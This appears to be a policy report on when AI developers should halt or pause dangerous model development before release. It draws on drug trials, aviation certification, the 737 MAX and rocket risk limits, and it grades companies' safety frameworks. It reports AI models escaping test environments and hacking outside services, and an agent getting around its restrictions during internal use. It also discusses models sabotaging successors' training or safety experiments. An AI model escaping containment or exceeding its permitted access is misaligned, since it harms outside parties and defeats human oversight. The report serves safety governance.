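# When to halt internal development of a dangerous AI capability before release

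## Why a model can be dangerous before its release

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They can write text and software, find flaws in other programs and, increasingly, carry out long tasks alone. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Staff typically spend weeks or months training, testing and using a new model inside the company before the public can use it. The model can already do harm during that time, and the company may have to call a halt. A halt means stopping or suspending a defined activity, such as a training run, a test or use by staff, because of the danger. A pause is a halt that the company means to be temporary. AI developers have few settled rules for such decisions. Drug companies and aircraft makers have much older rules, because they too must handle products before they know how dangerous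 they are.

Many AI developers built their safety policies around testing a finished model before deciding whether to release it to the public. Makers of cars and toys reasonably work this way, because their products mainly endanger the buyer. But a powerful model can endanger people who never buy or use it, as METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities before their own staff began using a model widely.

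### From pre-training to release

Pre-training is the first and largest stage. The model learns to predict text and other data as the training software adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. At this point the model has no tools and takes no actions, so it can affect almost nothing. But anyone who copies the file containing the weights has the model.

After the initial training comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards success. In The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, OpenAI staff described training the company's 2025 ChatGPT agent this way. They gave the model a set of tools in a closed environment and let it find out by experiment which tool to use when, across hundreds of thousands of virtual machines (simulated computers) at once. Much of the recent gain in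 ability comes from this later work. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, put growing weight on refinements after the initial training. So a dangerous skill may well appear in the middle of an RL run, when the model already has a browser and can execute code.

How far a model can reach with those tools depends on how well it is isolated. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had removed live internet access from the training of all its frontier models and replaced it with an offline copy of the web, according to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Until then, some outside connections had remained for routine purposes such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that OpenAI's own test attackers found weaknesses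 in almost every one of them.

During training, the developer saves and tests checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model. Testers looking for a dangerous ability need to find the most that the model can do, so they often use a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training and filters that make a public model refuse requests. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic kept such versions of its Mythos Preview model alongside the standard one. The version being tested can therefore be more dangerous than any version customers will use.

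The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff or systems use the model for real work. The developer now deliberately lifts restrictions on what the model can access. An OpenAI model at this stage can reach the wider internet, the staff's Slack messages, the company's code and its internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's safety procedures. The length of this stage varies. Delaney and colleagues give about six months for GPT-4, including safety testing, and at least six weeks for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had from 24 February 2026 and the public learned about on 7 April. For GPT-5, they could establish only that outside testers had it for three weeks.

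Release to customers is the last stage, and few outsiders can examine the model before then. Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) emphasizes this lack of outside scrutiny. When a public product misbehaves, people notice and the company often fixes it. Faults in internal use don't get this public attention, even though a model used internally has more privileged access and does higher-stakes work.

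OpenAI now divides a model's development and release into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies on isolation and monitoring during research because it cannot yet rely on the model's alignment, meaning the model's tendency to behave as its makers intend. OpenAI has to rely more on alignment later, as the model's access widens.

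### Four routes to harm

A model can do harm before release most directly by acting outside its test environment. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (models that carry out many steps on their own), according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such an escape to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were never passengers.

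Even a model that behaves well can be dangerous before release if someone steals its weights. The thief can retrain the copy to remove its safeguards and use it beyond the developer's control. Delaney and colleagues think an internal model's weights are probably no easier to steal than a public model's, and possibly harder. But the internal model is usually more capable, which makes it a more valuable target.

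An insider can also misuse the model without stealing it. Staff who work with a helpful-only version can use the model's full abilities without encountering refusals. Even a model built for good purposes can be misused, because many dangerous abilities are dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge or software can help or harm people.

The standard example comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug development company that was invited to speak at a Swiss arms-control conference about possible misuse of AI in its field. To prepare, its scientists took their own drug-design software, which normally penalized toxicity, and made it reward toxicity instead. Within hours it had generated 40,000 candidate toxic molecules, including a known nerve agent, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). The scientists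 made none of them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review, notes that the exercise demonstrated how easily someone can redirect such a tool, but that nobody tested whether the molecules are as toxic as the software predicted. The ease of redirecting it is worrying even without such a test. The scientists had spent decades using computers to improve health, and by their own account had never considered misuse. The case also complicates any plan to halt a "dangerous capability" while continuing the useful work, because here both used the same capability with different objectives.

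The last way a model can be dangerous before its release is through its successors. AI companies already use their models to write code and run research, and a model that speeds up this work brings the next, more dangerous one sooner. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of automation from the effect of speed. As automation removes people from the work, a rogue employee or a model with bad goals could corrupt a successor's training data or falsify a safety experiment without anyone noticing. If development is fast enough, new abilities arrive faster than safety teams can build protections or governments can learn that protections are necessary. A stolen model might also keep improving in the thief's hands.

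Escape has already happened and harmed outsiders. The argument that theft, insider misuse and runaway succession are dangerous rests mostly on what access would allow someone to do, and Clymer and colleagues call the mechanisms they propose for rapid self-improvement speculative. The estimates are therefore uncertain, but that is a poor reason to wait for an incident of each kind, particularly theft, which a developer cannot undo.

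### What a developer can stop

The narrowest halt stops one run. OpenAI introduced a system for this, Control Room, in November 2026, and *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each research job needs permission from a central service every time it requests output from a model. After an order to stop a job, the service denies that job's further requests and its output ends within 35 seconds, while all other jobs continue.

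A developer can suspend a whole class of work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused RL training on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks. Many jobs involving Astra, a then-unreleased model with possibly critical hacking ability, stayed suspended until engineers could move them to more secure systems.

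Restricting internal use means taking the model away from staff without changing its training. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company did this after a model built to work unattended for long periods got around its restrictions during internal use. OpenAI rebuilt the safeguards and then restored limited access.

A developer can also delay a training run before the dangerous model exists. In August OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run while it trained and tested at a smaller scale. This is probably the easiest time to stop, because there is no half-finished run to abandon. For a similar reason, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers do their risk work before the final training run.

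Finally, a developer can decline to release a model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners and decided against general release because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Withholding a model helps by keeping it from malicious customers, but it closes none of the four routes above. The model can still break out of a test, its weights are still on the company's servers, staff can misuse them, and the model can help to build its successor. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development "irrespective of deployment plans" once a model under development reaches Critical, the framework's highest danger level.

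Keeping a model in-house can increase the danger. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to grow reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, for fear of helping competitors. The gap between internal and public models would then widen, and the internal models would be more tempting to steal and receive less outside scrutiny.

Stopping a run keeps the model from acting through that run, and restricting internal use also limits what insiders can do with it, but both leave the weights in place. METR points out that training is much harder to reverse than use, because once a trained model exists, it can be stolen even if nobody ever runs it again. Only strong security, deletion or a decision not to train addresses the risk of theft.

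### The parts of a halting rule

Drug development and aviation both increase exposure in stages. A drug company first tests a compound in cells and animals. *From Algorithms to Assets*, a review of AI in drug discovery, notes that results can contradict each other across species, so these tests are an imperfect guide. Phase 1 then gives the drug to a few dozen people, mainly to learn what dose they tolerate. Phase 2 tests it in up to a few hundred patients for signs that it works. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. An aircraft maker starts on the ground, where engineers load the structure, run the engines and taxi the prototype. Test pilots then fly it, gently at first, and extend its speeds, loads and angles step by step. Airlines may carry passengers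 once the regulator certifies that the design meets its safety standards. In the United States, regulators are involved well before final approval, because a company needs clearance for the first human dose of a new drug and for the first flight of a prototype. Kwon and Casper observe that for AI, legal duties apply mainly at release.

Each stage needs a rule for stopping. Suppose doctors are running a phase 1 trial of a new cancer drug and have just raised the dose for a group of six patients. A complete rule has six parts.

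| Part | What it settles | In the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | How much harm is acceptable | A dose must cause severe side effects in fewer than one patient in three |
| Measurement | What staff check, and when | Blood tests twice a week and a weekly examination |
| Trigger | Which observation requires a halt | Two of the six patients have a severe side effect from a list written in advance |
| Authority | Who must act | The lead doctor stops that dose the same day and informs the safety committee |
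| Containment | What keeps harm small in the meantime | Only these six patients receive the dose, at a hospital that can treat a bad reaction |
| Restart condition | What must be true before work resumes | The committee has reviewed both cases and approved a lower dose |

The limit applies to the rate of severe side effects among everyone who might ever take the dose, which no one can observe directly. The trial therefore relies on a trigger that doctors can observe, two or more severe side effects among six patients, and this trigger is sometimes wrong. If the drug's true rate is 10 per cent, well below the limit, the trial will still halt unnecessarily about 11 per cent of the time. If the true rate is 50 per cent, the trial will fail to halt, also about 11 per cent of the time. Whoever writes the rule has to weigh these two errors against each other before the results come in.

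Developers' safety policies already contain some of these parts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests and accountability arrangements among the common features. Under the monitoring procedure that OpenAI published in August 2026, monitors page the safety, security and research teams when they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If those teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The procedure therefore has a measurement, a trigger and an authority, but no restart condition.

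## How much risk is too much, decided before testing begins

The doctors in the cancer trial set their limit before anyone took the drug. Regulators also set risk limits for aircraft and rockets, and express them as probabilities. It makes sense to set the limit early because a company that has already spent months and a great deal of money on a product will be tempted to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. But a limit only helps people who can estimate the risk, and AI developers mostly can't.

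### A probability for each severity

In the United States, the maker of a large passenger aircraft has to work out how the aircraft's systems could fail and how bad each failure would be. The worse the failure, the rarer it has to be. Section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets these requirements. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sorts failures into five categories by severity and gives numerical probability limits.

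| Severity | Typical effect | Highest tolerable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries, and much more work for the crew | About 1 in 100,000 |
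| Minor | Discomfort and slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |

The billion-to-one figure is easier to grasp for a whole fleet. Suppose airlines fly 1,000 aircraft of one type for 3,000 hours a year over 30 years. The fleet would fly 90 million hours, and a failure occurring at the maximum rate allowed for catastrophic failures would happen 0.09 times on average, so probably never.

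The figure comes from rough estimates. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and guessed that faulty systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore allowed systems to cause one severe accident per 10 million hours. Checking that all the possible catastrophic failures together stayed within this limit proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred of them and gave each an equal share, one per billion hours. The FAA has kept the numbers because aircraft designed this way have turned out to be acceptably safe, but it does not treat them as targets for the accident rate.

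An aircraft maker can't satisfy the FAA with a probability calculation alone. With very narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure seems, so the designer has to provide some kind of backup. The FAA also rejects a favourable calculation if experience shows that the failure can happen. Because nobody can test complex software in every possible state, the FAA accepts a disciplined development process instead of exhaustive tests, and the process must be stricter where a fault would do more harm.

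Human error doesn't fit the calculation either. The FAA considers it infeasible to put a probability on a pilot's mistake. If pilots would recognise the warning and the response wouldn't overload them, the maker may assume that they respond correctly. This assumption matters a lot because a failure that pilots can correct goes into a milder category than one they can't.

### A limit for each launch

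The aircraft rule covers a finished design that airlines will fly for decades. The rules for rockets are closer to an AI developer's problem, because they cover one activity at a time, including the first test flight of a rocket that may well explode. *Safety criteria*, section 450.101 of the same title of the Code of Federal Regulations, allows a launch only if the expected number of casualties among the public is no more than 1 in 10,000. A casualty is a death or serious injury, and the expected number is an average, so 10,000 launches at the limit would cause about one casualty in total.

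A second limit protects individuals. No member of the public may face more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty in any launch. Without this limit, a company could meet the collective one while exposing a single household to nearly all the danger. Workers at neighbouring launch sites are less protected, with a collective limit twice as high and an individual limit ten times as high.

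Suppose a company wants to launch a new rocket over an inhabited island. The figures below are made up, but a real company would calculate its own in a similar way.

| Part of the flight | Chance that the rocket breaks up | Average casualties if it does | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over cleared ground near the pad | 2 in 100 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 |
| Over the sea | 3 in 100 | 0.0002 | 0.000006 |
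| Over the island | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| Whole flight | | | 0.000066 |

The 0.05 for the island is the average number of people the falling debris would hurt. This assumes that it would hurt anyone within a total of 500 square metres and that 100 people live on each square kilometre. The company multiplies the 0.05 by the chance of a break-up over the island, does the same for the other parts of the flight, and adds the results. The total is about two-thirds of the limit. If the island has 100,000 residents and the debris could land anywhere on it, each resident's risk is about one in 2 billion, far below one in a million.

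The company still can't launch, because a separate provision limits the casualties a failure could cause, however unlikely the failure is. Any foreseeable failure must cause no more than 0.001 casualties on average outside the controlled area, and a failure over the island would cause 50 times that. The company has to install a system that ends the flight before the rocket can endanger the island, convince the FAA that the rocket is reliable enough, or change the route. So a low probability of failure does not automatically excuse a failure that would hurt many people.

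This calculation is credible because outsiders can check each input. Companies know how often earlier rockets failed, engineers can model how debris falls, and a census gives the number of people. The regulation requires a statistically valid analysis whose results are at least as cautious as the evidence from past accidents and tests. The International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety also recommends that regulators publish risk limits before anyone uses them, and set them low enough that no public casualties are statistically expected for many years. If there were 100 launches a year, all exactly at the US limit, they would cause one casualty per century on average.

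### How the method failed with the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It acted when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

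Boeing had assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would treat it like a runaway horizontal stabilizer, a fault they already knew. The stabilizer is the movable surface on the tail that tips the nose up or down. FAA guidance presumed that pilots would counter a runaway within four seconds, and Boeing used the same figure for MCAS.

Boeing had simulator results that contradicted this figure years before the first crash, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In November 2012, a Boeing engineer emailed colleagues about simulated runaways in a tightening turn. One pilot, with help from a colleague, had reacted in about four seconds, but another had taken more than ten and found the result catastrophic. The engineer asked whether to keep rating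 the failure as hazardous or raise it to catastrophic on the assumption that some pilots would be too slow. In later documents, Boeing rated it hazardous on the grounds that pilots would have training and would work as a team.

The choice of category mattered because the FAA's current table allows hazardous failures to happen a hundred times as often as catastrophic ones. Only catastrophic failures are also subject to the rule that no single fault may cause them. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out an MCAS that depended on one sensor, but Boeing's hazard assessment used a lower rating and did not require a second sensor.

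One slow pilot out of two is a tiny sample, and the average pilot might well have been faster. But the limits concern very rare events, so slow pilots matter more than the average one. If only one pilot in ten needed ten seconds, a false reading would have to occur less than once in 100 million flight hours to keep crashes within the catastrophic limit. These sensors sit outside the aircraft, where birds and boarding bridges sometimes hit them. The committee cites a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment.

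Boeing had other warnings. In December 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 a test pilot reported that MCAS kept counteracting his attempts to trim the aircraft, and participants in a review meeting concluded that false sensor readings did not justify a redesign. Boeing's engineers and test pilots also judged repeated activations no worse than a single one, but MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight.

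Official reviews found the same weakness in the reasoning. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, found no studies supporting the FAA's guidance on pilot reaction times. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that Boeing had never tested how pilots would cope with all the alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at once. It also found that pilots had not reacted as Boeing assumed on either of the two fatal flights, or on an earlier Lion Air flight that had the same fault but landed safely.

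The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that six internal Boeing documents repeated the ten-second result between 2015 and 2018, the last of them more than a year after the FAA had certified the aircraft. At least four Boeing employees authorized to act on the FAA's behalf had prepared, reviewed, approved or received these documents. The committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. The project's chief engineer said he learned of the result only while preparing for his interview with the committee in 2020.

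Boeing may not have broken a rule by not sharing the result. The committee found that the company had no obligation to do so, according to Business Jet Traveler, and took this as a strong argument for creating one. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reported that an unfinished FAA review found Boeing had complied with all the certification requirements, but implied that the assumptions about reaction time were faulty. Boeing had a limit and a measurement, but no rule required anyone to stop and reconsider the rating when a test contradicted the assumption behind it. Congress responded in 2020 with an aircraft certification law, and the FAA's current circular accordingly emphasizes that manufacturers should document pilot response times.

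### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

An AI developer could adopt a risk threshold like the one for rockets, a stated maximum for the probability and severity of harm. Most developers have instead chosen capability thresholds, which name an ability, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack unaided, and require action if a model has it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) wrote *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. They think risk thresholds are better in principle but capability thresholds are more usable for now.

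Governments and companies have not settled how to define too much risk. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards. They could define these thresholds by capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, so a company could call a risk intolerable without giving its probability.

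A risk threshold is defined in terms of harm itself, so a developer can compare a biological danger with a cyber danger in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and divide its safety budget accordingly. Capability thresholds set separately for each field may unintentionally tolerate very different levels of risk. A risk threshold also leaves the developer free to find the cheapest way of becoming safe enough. It settles what is acceptable before the results arrive, although, as Koessler and colleagues concede, a company that can't move the limit may be tempted to produce a conveniently low risk estimate instead. The hazardous rating for MCAS similarly spared Boeing a redesign, whatever the company's motives.

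Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the risk estimate among several people so that no one person controls the total. For a biological attack, separate assessors could judge how much a model helps with the idea, obtaining the organism, producing it in quantity, preparing it for use and releasing it. Regulators could also check the result or produce their own estimate.

Whoever sets a risk threshold must also decide which harms to include. US nuclear regulators measure the risk to individuals within one mile of a power station and to the population within 50 miles, but a stolen or escaped AI model could do harm anywhere. A limit on harm within 12 months would fit a company's annual planning but miss harm from a weapon that took several years to build. The right limit also depends on whether hazards are counted separately or together. US launch regulators once allowed 30 expected casualties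 per million launches for each of three hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast). When they merged these into one limit, they set it at 100 per million. An AI developer with separate thresholds for biology, hacking and loss of control would likewise have to track their combined risk.

Choosing the baseline is harder. For an existing danger such as cyberattacks, it makes sense to count only the harm a model adds. But if the baseline includes the models that competitors will probably build, every company can call its own contribution small and use that to justify acting recklessly.

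### The launch calculation for a training run

Suppose a developer wants to start a reinforcement learning run for a model that may be very good at hacking and biology. The developer considers two of the routes to harm, escape and theft, over one year. Every number in this table is invented.

| Route to harm | Chance that it happens | Chance that it then causes deaths | Deaths if it does | Expected deaths |
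|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model escapes and disrupts a hospital | 2 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 0.0001 |
| A thief takes the weights and uses them in an attack that would otherwise have failed | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Both | | | | 0.0101 |

The total is about a hundred times the limit for a rocket launch. If these were real estimates, and society judged AI as strictly as rockets, the run could not begin.

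Nobody can now reliably estimate the chance that a model will escape or the chance that an escaped model will kill someone. The chance of escape is easier to estimate, because a developer can count how often its models have broken out of their test environments, as happened at OpenAI in 2026. But those escapes involved particular models and barriers, and the next run will have a more capable model and, one hopes, better barriers. The chance that an escaped model kills someone is much harder to estimate, because the known escapes are few and provide little evidence about a harm that may be very rare.

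The chance of theft depends on the skill and intentions of spies and criminals. Governments know more about these than AI companies do but less about the companies' models, so neither has all the information needed to estimate it. What a thief would do with the model and how many people would die is largely guesswork, because no one has a record of past attacks with stolen frontier models to average.

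These uncertainties multiply. If each of the three inputs for theft is ten times too high, the expected deaths fall to 0.00001, a tenth of the launch limit. If each is ten times too low, they rise to 10. The estimate can vary by a factor of a million, and two sensible people could easily disagree by a factor of ten on each input. The developer could justify either starting or cancelling the run. The analysis would also fail the test that US law applies to rockets, because there are no relevant past accidents or experiments to check it against.

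Even with better estimates, someone would still have to decide how strict to be. The theft row is a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of how regulators treat accidents of that size. Under British limits for transporting dangerous substances, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable and 1 in 1 million is acceptable, so the theft risk would fall in between. Under Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels, anything above 1 in 1 billion is unacceptable, so the theft risk would be 10,000 times too high.

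In many industries, a company whose risk falls between two such limits must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which in practice means adding protection until the cost of more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. AI developers could borrow this approach, but they would also need an upper limit, and regulators have found no standard way to choose one. They have looked at the risks people accept when driving, weighed costs against benefits or, most often, copied another industry's limit. Koessler and colleagues think governments have more right than companies to choose the limit, because the choice involves judgements about the value of lives and the benefits of AI. Companies already make this choice implicitly whenever they start a large training run.

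### Capability thresholds as a substitute

Testers can give a model a hacking task and see whether it succeeds. The result is uncertain, but far less so than an estimate of how many people the model might kill. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls capability thresholds an effective compromise. The Forum is an industry body of AI developers, so it has an interest in limits its members can manage, but Koessler and colleagues, who are independent of it, reach much the same view. They add that capability thresholds can trigger fast responses, including a pause, which matters for a run in progress, when there may be no time to commission a risk estimate.

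Before a training run starts, the developer has no new model to test but knows roughly how much computation the run will use. Larger runs have tended to produce more capable models. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. But the Frontier Model Forum points out that a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless, so a compute threshold is useful only for deciding which runs need a closer look.

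The main objection to capability thresholds is that risk also depends on who can reach the model, what the model can reach, how well the developer guards it and how well society can defend itself. Two developers' models might get the same score on a hacking test, even though one developer trains its model on an offline copy of the web and the other allows live internet access. A threshold based on the score treats them alike. It could stop the careful developer unnecessarily or, if set with careful developers in mind, let the careless one continue.

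A developer can partly answer this objection by deriving the capability threshold from a risk threshold. Koessler and colleagues propose that the developer first choose an acceptable risk, then map how a model could cause harm, and finally find the level of ability at which the risk would become too high. To use the invented figures for theft, suppose the limit is 0.0001 expected deaths, the chance of theft is 1 in 100, and a successful attack would kill 1,000 people. The model must then give a thief no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The developer sets the capability threshold at the level of skill where experts think the chance would exceed that. If better security cuts the chance of theft to 1 in 1,000, the model can give the thief up to a 1 in 10,000 chance. The right threshold therefore changes with the safeguards, even if the model stays the same.

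This forces the developer to consider how likely a harm is, but it does not make the threshold accurate, because the inputs are as uncertain as before. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability *could* lead to a disaster, which can make thresholds too strict when other barriers would prevent the disaster.

Outcome-based thresholds are a newer alternative, which the Frontier Model Forum traces to Meta. The developer lists intolerable outcomes and describes scenarios in which someone could use a model to cause them. Testers then check whether the model would uniquely enable one of these scenarios. This takes circumstances into account more than a test of skill alone does. But a model that only makes an attack easier might pass, because the attacker could have managed without it, even though slightly better odds for a thousand attackers can add up to a great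 deal of harm.

Until estimates of risk improve, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. That seems right for setting capability thresholds, but it is riskier for deciding whether to stop a run, because a company can always find other considerations that favour carrying on. A capability threshold can be binding, but only while its assumptions hold, such as who has access to the model and whether it can reach the internet. A developer would have to write these assumptions down beside the threshold and reset it when a test contradicts them. Boeing recorded both the four-second and the ten-second reaction in the same paragraph of its documents, but no one was required to act on the difference.

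## What AI developers' written policies say about stopping

METR's review found that AI developers' safety policies commonly include conditions for halting development. Some companies promise to stop, while others say only that they might. Even a company that promises to stop may decide for itself when the promise applies.

### How firmly companies commit to a halt

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria. The researchers, from SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, adapted the criteria from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy scored 0 per cent on a criterion it didn't mention, 25 per cent if it addressed it partially, 50 per cent if moderately, and so on up to 100. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".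 One researcher gave the first scores on most criteria and a second on governance, then two others checked all the scores.

Every company scored badly, including Anthropic, which came first with 34 per cent, and OpenAI, which came second with 33. Meta scored 21, Google DeepMind 20, Microsoft 18, xAI 16 and Magic, a much smaller developer, 11. The median was 18. The standard was deliberately demanding, so low scores don't prove negligence. But a company that combined the best provision from any of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54, so most could do much better by copying provisions that already exist.

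One criterion was whether the company would pause development if it couldn't provide the safeguards its own policy required. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored highest, with 50 per cent each. The other eight companies scored 25 per cent or less. The score looks generous for xAI, which says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if it finds the risks "material and unjustifiable".

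The grades measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. xAI promised to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. A company could also score well by defining a threshold clearly and setting it far too high.

The table compares seven of the policies. The rows for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Magic rely on the study by Stelling and colleagues. The Anthropic row describes the company's current policy on AI research, which is newer than the version they graded.

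| Developer | What counts as too dangerous | Halt during development? | Who decides | Exceptions and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Critical" capability, which could open new ways of causing severe harm | Yes, until safeguards are sufficient | Company leadership, advised by a safety group | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
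| Anthropic | AI that could replace all its researchers, or that doubles the pace of progress | Not automatically | The company, which has a responsible scaling officer | No pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor |
| Google DeepMind | A "Critical Capability Level", linked to a "heightened risk of severe harm" | No clear commitment | No dedicated risk officer described | No limit on acceptable risk from misaligned models |
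| Meta | A model that would "uniquely enable" a listed catastrophe | Yes, if safeguards fail | No dedicated risk officer described | Does not cover a model that only makes an already possible attack easier |
| Microsoft | A high-risk level of capability | No clear commitment | Mentions a risk role without details | Lists safeguards against misuse without matching them to capability levels |
| xAI | Risks it considers "material and unjustifiable" | Possibly, and temporarily | No dedicated risk officer described | The final policy dropped capability thresholds that were in the draft |
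| Magic | Severe harm, defined partly in numbers | No clear commitment | No dedicated risk officer described | No maximum probability for that harm |

Stelling and colleagues also found that the policies often leave it unclear who has the final say or a veto. In the cancer trial, by contrast, everyone knows that the lead doctor is the one who stops the dose.

### OpenAI's rule for Critical models

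OpenAI makes the clearest promise of the seven. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model with High capability could make existing ways of causing severe harm worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could create new ways of causing such harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize associated risks during development". OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking.

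The rule allows OpenAI to keep training a Critical model if the safeguards are sufficient. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI described its security measures in detail for High models but not for Critical ones. They gave it 10 per cent, the lowest score they mention on this point, because it declined to state how much security would be enough. Without that standard, an outsider who knew that a model was Critical couldn't tell whether OpenAI had to stop.

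OpenAI also judges its own safeguards. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior safety staff, reviews them and advises the company's leadership, which makes the final decision. The group can recommend more tests or stronger protection, but it can't order a halt.

OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer.

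This exception is reasonable for some kinds of misuse after release, because strict safeguards on OpenAI's model protect fewer people if criminals can already use a rival's unguarded model. But the argument is much weaker for a model still in development. A rival's release might make OpenAI's weights less attractive to steal, but it doesn't make OpenAI's model less likely to break out of a test. OpenAI would lose little by limiting the exception to safeguards for released models.

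The public admission is the most useful condition, because outsiders would at least know that OpenAI had changed its standard. The condition about overall risk is harder to apply, because once a rival's dangerous model is available, almost any further model will seem to add little risk. Koessler and colleagues identified this problem with baselines.

OpenAI wrote a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European legal requirements. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework. The threshold for a severe incident is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But the *Frontier Governance Framework* concentrates on release. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has added protection,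 but the rule does not mention a training run in progress. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve continued development and internal use. The framework applies to internal models only in some cases, where the danger comes from a model getting around human oversight.

Two features of the legal policy would still be valuable in a halting rule. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. It also records why it considers a risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement.

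### How Anthropic's pledge to pause changed

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and other leading companies followed with their own versions. Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stronger safeguards at each level. The company defined the first levels immediately and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that the next limit would be set before commercial pressure could influence it.

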